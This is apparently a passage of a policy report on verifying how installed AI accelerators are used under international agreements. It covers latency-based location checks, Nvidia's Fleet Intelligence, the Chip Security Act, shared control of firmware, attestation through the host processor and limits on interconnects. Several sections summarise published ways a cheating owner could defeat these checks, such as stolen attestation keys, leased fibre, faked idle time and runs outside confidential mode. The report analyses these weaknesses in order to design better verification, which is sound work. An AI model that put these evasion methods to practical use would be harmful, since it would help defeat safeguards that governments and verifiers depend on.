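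None of these arrangements restricts a chip that never receives the update. Inspectors could check the machines a state declares, but not accelerators running older firmware in a building they don't know about. One percent of the 1.12 million accelerators that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Chinese owners is about 11,000 chips, more than five times the number DeepSeek used to train V3, though some would be slower. A licensing scheme for installed chips therefore needs a nearly complete inventory, which the firmware cannot provide, before it can limit a state that intends to cheat.

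## Location-reporting software and control over updates

A licensing scheme for installed chips needs a list of where the chips are, and software can keep part of that list current. Location reporting is the retrofit closest to use. Nvidia already gives data centres a free program that monitors their accelerators, and the US Congress may soon require some form of location check on exported chips. The software imposes less on owners than licensing firmware does, because they can inspect and remove it. That also makes it weak against owners who want to cheat, and fixing this means giving somebody else control over the chip's firmware.

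### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to locate an accelerator. Its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead recommends measuring how long messages take to travel.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. And since light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

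(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because the calculation leaves out delays in the routers and the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore got a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away.

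Many connections are too slow for message timing to locate chips well. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. A round trip above 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to the chips, with direct connections to them.

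An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 messages and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a message down. Timing messages between the landmarks would also show how delay relates to distance in each region. The plan cites a European experiment that used 80 landmarks and located machines to within about 100 km.

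### What delay, relays and stolen keys do to the result

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies. The delay makes the chip look farther away, so it cannot help a smuggler whose chip must answer a nearby landmark within 10 milliseconds. It can help if the verifier estimates the chip's position from several landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

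A relay near the landmark does not help the owner either, as long as the key stays in the chip. The relay has to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature, so the delay still includes the travel time over the full distance.

A faster line is more useful to an owner because it can make a chip seem closer to the verifier than it is. Verifiers who calibrate their estimates on ordinary internet traffic assume some congestion and detours, and an owner can avoid both by leasing a private fibre. IAPS estimates that this costs roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is trivial for a state. Signals in private fibre still travel no faster than 200 km per millisecond, but a radio link could come close to 300, and a 10-millisecond reply would then prove only that the chip was within 1,500 km. A cautious verifier could assume the higher speed in every test, but IAPS warns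 that chips in their declared locations might then fail to prove it more than half the time.

A stolen key defeats the method, because a computer beside the landmark can use it to answer for a chip on another continent. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. It is not yet known whether this would work on hundreds of thousands of ageing chips, or against an owner trying to imitate a fingerprint.

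Most accelerators cannot send network messages themselves, so the host CPU has to pass them on. The accelerator must sign each timed reply, because if the CPU replies alone, the landmark locates only the CPU.

These methods come from work on smuggling, where the verifier wants to know which country a chip is in. A treaty verifier usually knows that already, since China, for example, would have no reason to hide that its declared chips are in China. The verifier would instead need to know whether the chips are still in the declared building, and timing is too coarse to show that. An error of a tenth of a millisecond in the round-trip time changes the estimated distance by 10 km, enough to confuse a declared data centre with a secret one across the city. Landmarks inside the country would improve the precision, but the owner's intelligence services could compromise them. IAPS cites a study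 in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

Location reports could still show a treaty verifier that a declared chip had left the country or stopped responding, and inspectors would then have to find out why.

### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia's program, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The customer installs a small agent on each host computer. The agent sends readings of power, temperature, use and faults to an online service run by Nvidia, where the customer can see all its machines grouped by site. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change how a machine is set up.

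Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre GPU: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get daily attestation, in which Nvidia compares each GPU's signed firmware report with the expected values. Hopper chips can also sign such reports, but the service does not offer the check for them. A100s, from the earlier Ampere generation, are not on the list of supported chips.

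How well the program locates chips is less clear. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the program would estimate location, starting with Blackwell chips, from the time a machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's launch announcement describes grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them and does not mention using communication time. A site label supplied by the customer does not give a verifier evidence of where the chips are.

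Owners can decline to use the service, which Nvidia called "opt-in" and "customer-installed" when it announced the project in December 2025. A smuggler would not install it, and neither would a government that wanted to hide its machines. An agreement could require owners to run the agent, but they could alter it or feed it false readings, as they could with a driver. The attestation covers the GPU's firmware, so it would not reveal a change to the agent.

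### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June its text was proposed as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timing check, a periodic on-site audit, or a trusted company's statement that it can account for every chip.

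The Act only partly covers chips already sold. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays in the same foreign data centre with the same user would not need a mechanism. If the user sold it, the new transfer would bring it under the rule. Commerce could also verify the owner and location of chips already exported and keep a register of them. The amendment requires no hardware changes, which suits a retrofit. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so the Act would give a rival government no assurance about American data centres.

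Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the audits need only be periodic and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or on very short notice. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirements, rather than a year. The committee's March version required a rule obliging companies to report chips that fail the check, but under the June amendment the rule only "may include" such an obligation.

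The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026), a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account is plausible, since Nvidia already sells chips that can sign messages and runs servers that could time them. Even if Nvidia can build the location check, a capable owner might still be able to defeat it.

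*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that timing checks backed by physical inspections are the most robust and feasible option. It also warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It calls the cost "non-trivial", whereas IAPS had estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

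On 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed for three bills and that Congress might release the combined text within days. The Act was one of three bills under consideration in November, so it is probably among them. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

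### The argument over backdoors

The prospect of tracking had already caused a dispute with China. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

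Nvidia denied the regulator's allegation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software that December. The allegation rested on statements by unnamed experts, and outsiders cannot fully check the denial while parts of Nvidia's firmware are encrypted.

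American critics of the Act raised a related fear. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could use a mandatory mechanism to find sensitive chips or disable them. The Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This is an overstatement, because under the June wording nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban.

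A state that owns Nvidia chips has at least as much reason to worry about what Nvidia could add later, perhaps on the US government's orders, as about what is in the chips today. The state can currently refuse any update it distrusts. Under an agreement that relied on firmware, it would have to install approved releases and could not go back to older ones. One of those releases might contain code that halts the chip on a certain date. The retrofit would thus give the US government the power to disable chips, which the Chinese government already accuses it of having.

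### Sharing control of updates

One remedy is to require several parties to approve each firmware release. Petrie suggested joint signatures for licences, and the same idea could apply to firmware. Cryptographers can divide a private key into shares so that signing requires, for example, any two of three holders. They produce an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no new circuitry to check it.

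Chips already in service accept a key that the maker created whole and may have copied, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The parties would have to generate a new key in shares from the start, then make each chip accept it and permanently reject the old one. Nvidia lists key revocation among the H100's features, which covers the rejection. Nvidia would have to disclose whether an H100 can also accept a key that Nvidia did not choose. If the only replacements are spare keys that the maker approved at the factory, revoking one leaves the maker holding the rest.

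An update could instead add a second check that makes the chip refuse later releases without the other parties' signatures. But the original check beneath it would still accept the maker's key, so the maker could sign a replacement without the second check.

Joint approval would also slow security fixes. AMD released firmware for its MI300X about every seven weeks over the period its published list covers. If every party had a veto, a government could delay a fix while its own hackers exploited the flaw. A two-of-three rule with a neutral third member would prevent a single party from blocking a fix, but the other two could then approve an update over the owner's objection.

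Baker and colleagues' proposal to transfer approval of updates from the maker to the verifier faces the same obstacle with old keys. It also requires a verifier that both sides trust. CSET recommends that a third party run the landmark servers, but it envisions one certified by the US Commerce Department, and China would be unlikely to accept that party as neutral. An international body would need its own firmware engineers and access to the maker's source code to understand the files it was approving.

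Opening the firmware is technically easier because it needs no new keys. The maker would publish the source code, and each party would compile it and compare the result with the chip's attestation. Nvidia's open monitoring agent is a small precedent, but it runs on the host, and publishing the firmware would expose far more of the company's design. The owner could refuse any release that did not match the published code, and the verifier could notice a mismatch if the chip's signed report was accurate. Nvidia could still sign a secret version, however. The start-up code built permanently into the chip would need a separate examination.

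With Huawei's chips, the roles reverse, and the United States is the party that has to worry about the maker.

| Proposed reply | Nvidia chips in China | Huawei chips in China |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties sign each update | Protects China from a hostile release, if the chips can reject Nvidia's old key | Protects the United States from a secret release, if Huawei's old key is really unusable |
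| An agreed verifier approves updates | Removes Nvidia's control; China must trust the verifier | Removes Huawei's control; China must let an outsider govern its own maker's chips |
| Open firmware | China can check a release before installing it | The United States can read the code, but depends on Huawei's keys to know that the chips run it |

The same problem affects location checks. Huawei could keep copies of the keys it puts into new chips, and a computer next to a landmark could then respond on behalf of any of those chips without anybody opening a machine. Hardware fingerprints would avoid this dependence on Huawei's keys if inspectors recorded them from the chips themselves rather than taking a list from Huawei. Inspectors could also choose Ascend boards at random and read the stored firmware in a laboratory to test the published code without relying on a report signed with Huawei's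 keys. China could ask for the same access to Nvidia chips in American data centres.

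## Attestation through the host processor

Location checks and firmware approval both depend on a signed reply from a single chip, but attestation can cover much more when the host CPU takes part. The CPU signs a statement about the software that controls the accelerator, the accelerator signs one about its own firmware, and a program running on both can then sign a record of the work. Recent Nvidia servers can do this without new hardware, and cloud companies already offer it to their customers. A state owner would use it differently, since it owns the server, chooses the software, and needs to convince a rival.

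### From power-on to session keys

The chain starts on the host, where recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a confidential virtual machine. This is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that holds a whole operating system in memory the processor encrypts, so nothing else on the server can read it. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The processor then signs the measurements with a key certified by its maker.

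Nvidia's accelerators cannot enter their own confidential mode without such a host. Nvidia has published little about how the GPU then starts up and produces its attestation report, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting messages between an H100 and its drivers. The chip's management processors start one after another, and each runs only firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. Only one of them, called SEC2, can access an identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign the report.

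A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine then examines the GPU in four steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU's signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplies the others.
2. It asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
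3. It requests the signed report, which contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings.
4. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.

Session keys encrypt the data that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases these keys only after the whole chain has been verified. Gu and colleagues found a slightly different order on the H100. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret during start-up and derive 44 keys from it, and the user decides after verification whether to switch the GPU to its ready state.

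A cloud customer who runs this check wants an honest answer, but under a treaty the user running it is the prover, who could skip it or invent the result. The foreign verifier would therefore have to receive both signed reports itself. Each report would have to contain a new random number chosen by the verifier, so that the prover could not replay old ones. The verifier would also have to approve the virtual machine's software beforehand and know its fingerprint.

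Two of the four steps rely on Nvidia's online services. If Nvidia revoked the certificates of chips in China, perhaps on the US government's orders, the chips would still compute, but their owners could no longer prove compliance in the usual way.

### A signed record of a training run

The start-up reports cover only the initial software. According to Petrie and Aarne, two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are working to extend these reports into a record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, the hardware keys of the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software, and a session key signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the detailed logs can check that the signatures match the files. If the developer later claimed to have used a different data set, the signatures would not match.

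A government is unlikely to hand a rival's auditors the code and data behind its best model. Petrie and Aarne propose automating the audit, so that the protected software signs a certificate stating only that the run passed. They suggest three ways to build the check:

- Developers write their training programs with a set of approved functions that refuse forbidden work.
- The software scans the code and usage data and works out what kind of job it is.
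- The developer makes a specific claim, such as that the run stayed below a size limit, and the software tests only that claim.

All three are harder if the owner disguises the work. The software cannot rely on inspecting the files that leave the cluster, because the owner could encode a forbidden model's weights in a file that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues would have the owner declare whether each job is training or inference, and which parts of memory hold the weights and the data. The software would then check the declaration against what the chips do. During training, for example, accelerators repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in that traffic. Baker and colleagues list tests that work reliably despite deliberate disguise among the open research problems.

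An owner training on many machines could also cheat by connecting accelerators that keep records to others that don't, and doing the forbidden part of the work on the second group. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check that another has a certificate signed by the verifier before exchanging data with it. Alternatively, the CPU coordinating the cluster could list every chip in the record, so that the verifier could spot an unauthorised one.

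### What a valid report proves

A valid report and workload record show that a given run took place in a given environment, but they do not establish several other things a treaty verifier would want to know.

| Claim | Does a valid report support it? |
|---|---|
| A genuine accelerator signed the report | Yes, if nobody else holds its key |
| Its firmware matched the maker's reference values | Yes, at the time of signing |
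| A particular program ran on particular data | Yes, with a workload record, if the protected environment was secure |
| The same firmware stayed in place afterwards | Only with further checks |
| The machine is in the declared building | No |
| No other run took place | No |
| The owner has no machines outside the scheme | No |

Recent work on a protocol for connecting to protected servers shows why location is on the list. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The weakness affected products including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages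 privately. A treaty verifier who checked a declared machine remotely could be similarly misled if a compliant server elsewhere responded in its place.

### Runs that leave no record

An owner can train a forbidden model without forging any records by shutting down the confidential virtual machine, starting an ordinary one, and training the model there. The records the verifier receives would be genuine, but some would be missing. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to narrow this completeness gap.

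One option is to have each chip keep a count of its certificates in storage that the owner cannot reset. The verifier would ask for the count and compare it with the number of certificates received. But the count is useful only if the record-keeping firmware is always running, and owners can often turn off secure boot. An update could probably remove that option, though manufacturers who tried this in the past left flaws that attackers could exploit. Alternatively, the verifier could send queries at random times and require an answer within moments, but this might be impossible at a site that isolates its machines from outside networks for security.

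Another option uses ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would give each chip a password at start-up and ask for it back later. A chip that still had the password could not have restarted with different software in the meantime. Hardware faults often interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run, so innocent restarts would be common, and the owner would have to explain each one.

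The verifier could also add up computing time. Each certificate would state how many GPU-hours the job took, and the total should come close to what the owner's chips could have delivered. Suppose a site with 10,000 accelerators reports on 90 days of work:

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 21.6 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek's V3 run took about 2.75 million GPU-hours, or 13 percent of that total. An owner could hide a run of that size by persuading the verifier that its chips were idle or under repair 13 percent of the time. The verifier would need independent measurements, such as power readings, to tell idle chips from busy ones.

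According to Ansari, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. These counters are a poor substitute for attestation through the host processor, because they were designed for debugging and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for metering a chip whose owner is an adversary.

Tying licence renewals to a chip's latest certificates would also help, but like the other methods, it works only on chips the verifier knows about.

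### Which installed chips can do this

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, so A100s and older chips don't have it. Some A100s can sign a report about their firmware, but none can protect a job while it runs, so the owner could change the work after the chip signed the report.

| Accelerator | Confidential computing available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and older | None | Cannot protect a running job |
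| H100, first releases | One GPU per confidential virtual machine | Too small for large training runs |
| H100, later releases | Several GPUs in one server | Links between the GPUs are not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Several GPUs in one server, with encrypted links | No direct transfers between servers |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | A research prototype | Needs new firmware signed by Huawei |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described the first H100 version, which worked in a single server with an Intel or AMD processor but not with Nvidia's own Grace CPUs, the host processors in the GB200 NVL72. A later update allowed a confidential virtual machine to use several H100s together. To preserve speed, Nvidia left the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted, so an attacker with access to the links or their switches might read or alter the data. Even when the owner is a state, which has no secrets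 from itself, the verifier needs the links protected, because an owner who could alter the traffic could make the GPUs work on something other than what the record lists.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink too, which solves the problem inside one server. Between servers, accelerators normally pass data straight to the NIC, but confidential mode blocks this. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must instead go through the host CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted channel. The channel ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests, while Nvidia's ConnectX-8 NIC can carry 100. They did not test a job that used more than one server, and a run on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 would need 256 servers with eight GPUs each. A new standard called TDISP would let the accelerator and the NIC exchange data directly inside the protected area, but both devices must support it, and the software is still incomplete.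 Until TDISP is ready, attestation suits jobs that fit in one server much better than the large training runs that most concern a verifier.

### What it costs on Blackwell

In a paper dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each job once with the mode on and once with it off, using the same machine, disks and model files. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover activity could distort the result. An early test without a restart showed a 16 percent slowdown for a job whose actual slowdown was 2 percent.

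| Job | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% more time per step |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
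| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

In confidential mode, calculations run at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in this mode, compared with 3.45 outside it. A program that sends about 180 instructions for each step of its output slows down a great deal unless it bundles them together. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. Software changes can therefore remove most of the slowdown for inference on a single GPU.

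Training is different because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links, which software cannot avoid. Asad and Grunseid summarise the added training time as 10 to 13 percent, but that range leaves out their own result of 24 percent for 8-bit numbers. They recommend the 16-bit format for confidential training. At 13 percent more time per step, 100,000 accelerators would do the work of about 88,500.

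Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that owners might tolerate a cost increase from verification of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with support from top leadership. The overhead for well-configured inference falls within the 1 to 2 percent or 5 percent limit. Training would need the 20 percent limit, even before counting the unknown overhead of connecting many servers. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

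### Huawei's design and the two roots of trust

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a design from researchers at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, trusts only the accelerator and treats the rest of the server, including the host CPU, as hostile. The researchers built a prototype on an Ascend 910A, an older chip than those Huawei now sells, by modifying its firmware but not its hardware.

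In this design, the model and data reach the accelerator encrypted. The firmware cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks that the host has supplied the right code in the right order, decrypts the model and data, and runs the job. It encrypts the results before the host can copy them. Huawei fuses a key into the chip to identify the device, and the chip starts only with firmware that Huawei has signed.

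Dhar and colleagues report that inference slowed by 0.91 percent on a very small language model and 0.028 percent on one with 8 billion parameters. These figures don't cover training across many chips, the workload that encryption slowed most on Blackwell. Still, the prototype is good evidence that Huawei could add confidential computing to some installed Ascends with a firmware update. The prototype also has the advantage of not relying on a server processor, since researchers have extracted keys from those.

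Both companies' designs depend on a root of trust, the manufacturer's key or certificate on which trust in all the others rests. An American verifier checking Nvidia servers in China could accept this, having reason to trust Nvidia and Intel. A Chinese verifier checking the far larger number of Nvidia servers in the United States would have to trust companies that answer to the American government. To cheat, that government might order Nvidia to certify a GPU that did not exist, and a computer could then sign records of work that was never done. American verifiers would have the same worry about Huawei.

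Inspectors could catch reports from chips that don't exist by visiting the machines, recording each chip's public key, and rejecting reports from any chip not on the list. But a manufacturer that had secretly kept copies of the private keys could still forge reports from the listed chips.

Baker and colleagues also consider how a verifier could check a rival's hardware. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, and compare scans with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by working on many copies at once, each stripped to a different layer. The scans might reveal a hidden circuit, but not whether the maker had kept a copy of a key. To avoid relying on the maker's reference values, the two sides could jointly simulate a correct start-up and record the measurements themselves. The maker would have to disclose far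 more about its chips than Nvidia or Huawei does now. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as another open problem.

### When the owner can open the server

Nvidia designed its confidential computing to withstand an owner with considerable access. According to Gu and colleagues, the company assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU, and remove the GPU from the server. Nvidia does not claim to protect against someone who opens the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues also found that some control information sent between the CPU and GPU was unprotected, which might partly undermine the integrity of the work. They reported this to Nvidia.

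The host processor has proved the more vulnerable of the two. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used cheap off-the-shelf equipment to extract attestation keys from current Intel server processors and cryptographic keys from AMD ones. SC Media reported that attackers could also use stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation. An owner with such a key could run a job outside the protected area and still produce a report that passed every check.

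Intel's security notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD has no plans for a fix either. This position is reasonable for the cloud market, where the people with access to the servers usually work for a company that would lose its customers if it attacked them. But a treaty verifier has to worry about the attackers that Intel leaves out. The problem was still unsolved in September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access could forge the evidence that Intel's confidential virtual machines rely on.

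If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, one stolen key could support false records for a whole data centre. If the verifier keeps a list of which processor belongs in which server, the owner must repeat the attack on each machine. For a run the size of DeepSeek's, that would mean attacking 256 servers, which a state laboratory could probably manage if each took hours rather than weeks.

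Keys are not the only weakness. The count of 55 flaws found in Intel's and AMD's protection technologies during 2024 is partly a sign that people were looking, and a product with no reported flaws may simply have had less scrutiny. Baker and colleagues therefore also examined how chip companies search for flaws, and found the following:

- Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel said that its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.
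- Nvidia said that it had no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws.
- Leading AI chips lack a hardware security module, a separate region of the chip used only for security.

Gu and colleagues' findings suggest that the last criticism is a little too strong for the H100, because Nvidia designed SEC2 specifically for confidential computing and gave it sole access to the identity key. But the general-purpose GPU System Processor still negotiates the session keys, so a flaw in it could be just as serious.

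Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they say the existing features may be good enough. Petrie and Aarne think a TEE probably does not secure software against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

### Making the attack visible

Petrie and Aarne propose restricting that access. They suggest combining attestation with tamper evidence, additional sensors, and intelligence agencies that look for efforts to defeat the system. Attestation means that an owner who knows of no software flaw must open servers to falsify a training record, and seals and cameras can show that somebody has done so. Without attestation, the owner can falsify the record by editing a file, which leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

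Random inspections could be effective at this scale. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers and the owner has opened 256 of them. If inspectors chose 150 at random, the chance of including at least one altered server would be:

1 − (1 − 256 ÷ 12,500)^150 ≈ 95 percent

If they recognised only half of the altered servers they examined, the chance of catching one would still be about 79 percent.

Chips already in use have been in their owners' hands for years, so a state that expected an agreement could extract the keys and restore the servers before any inspector arrived. Seals added later would be intact, but the stolen keys would still work. The parties would therefore want new attestation keys for the host processors after the seals were added, if the hardware allowed it. Nvidia's identity key is permanent, so a GPU whose key had leaked could never again give trustworthy reports. The published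 attacks took keys from host processors rather than GPUs, but a state could have an unpublished method that works on GPUs.

Independent measurements could expose some uses of a stolen key, because a false record would have to match the site's electricity use and network traffic. However, confidential computing encrypts much of that traffic, which makes it harder for an outside monitor to check. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways around this. If the hardware permits, the owner could disclose the encryption keys to analysis chips that stay under its own supervision. Alternatively, the owner could leave confidential computing off during normal operation and use it only for occasional tests on a small fraction of the machines, but then most of the evidence would have to come from the monitors.

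## Limits on interconnects and network switches

A frontier training run needs thousands of accelerators to exchange results every few seconds, but a finished model that answers text questions needs fast links only within a small group of chips. A verifier who doubts the chips' reports could therefore restrict the links between groups, which inspectors can see and trace by hand. Five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such limits.

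### Why training needs fast links

One group of chips would take years to process a frontier model's training text, so developers make many copies of the model, give each copy its own group of chips, and divide the text among them. For each batch of text, every group computes gradients, which are numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. After every batch, each group has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains.

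For a model with a trillion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a single link, one exchange would take:

At 400 Gb/s: (16 × 10^12) ÷ (400 × 10^9) = 40 seconds

At 1 Mb/s: (16 × 10^12) ÷ 10^6 = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

Large runs need thousands of steps, and a thousand exchanges at the lower speed would take about 500 years. But a group uses many fast links at once, and operators keep buying faster ones. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a data centre whose builders gave each GPU 800 Gb/s of bandwidth to other racks, twice as much as in the reference design. The paper also warns that too little bandwidth can stall distributed training.

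Sending text takes far less bandwidth than training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates the bandwidth that a group of 128 H100s needs for each, using Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Ordinary training needs about 131 GB/s in each direction, while reading users' prompts at full speed needs about 85 KB/s, or 1.5 million times less.

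### Small pods with slow links between them

Scher and Thiergart propose to use that gap by dividing a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips. Inside a pod, the chips keep their usual links of 400 Gb/s or more. All traffic in or out passes through a device with a physical switch that allows either full speed or 1 Mb/s. Cameras and random inspections confirm the switch's position and the cable layout. Inspectors never need to see the owner's code, data or model weights, which makes this easier to accept than most forms of verification. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years, and inspectors could start by unplugging cables.

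The 1 Mb/s limit is based on the assumption that a cheater would be good at saving bandwidth. If the cheater could make data exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, training would need 13.1 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s. The limit, which equals 125 KB/s, would still slow that run about 100-fold while leaving room for 85 KB/s of text.

Clymer's essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supports the figure with a different estimate. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month in late 2025 on computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s. That is about 6,000 tokens per second for every 100 H100s, or around 20 KB/s. Clymer suggests a limit of 100 KB/s per rack.

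A cheater could also split the model by layers, with each pod handling a few layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. This takes less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that 1 Mb/s between pods would carry only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

Under the 1 Mb/s limit, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest switching to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, but leave the details to later work. At 400 Gb/s the model loads in 16 seconds, but in the same time a pod could send out a complete copy of a model it had been secretly training. The verifier would have to make the fast channel carry data only inward or, as Clymer suggests, check that only models on an approved list cross it.

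Chip count is also a poor measure of a pod's computing power. Manufacturers now sell large groups of accelerators as single products with fast links built in. By the rated speeds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack equals about 164 H100s, and Huawei's CloudMatrix, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, equals about 233. To bring a CloudMatrix down to 128 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to divide a network that Huawei designed as one piece.

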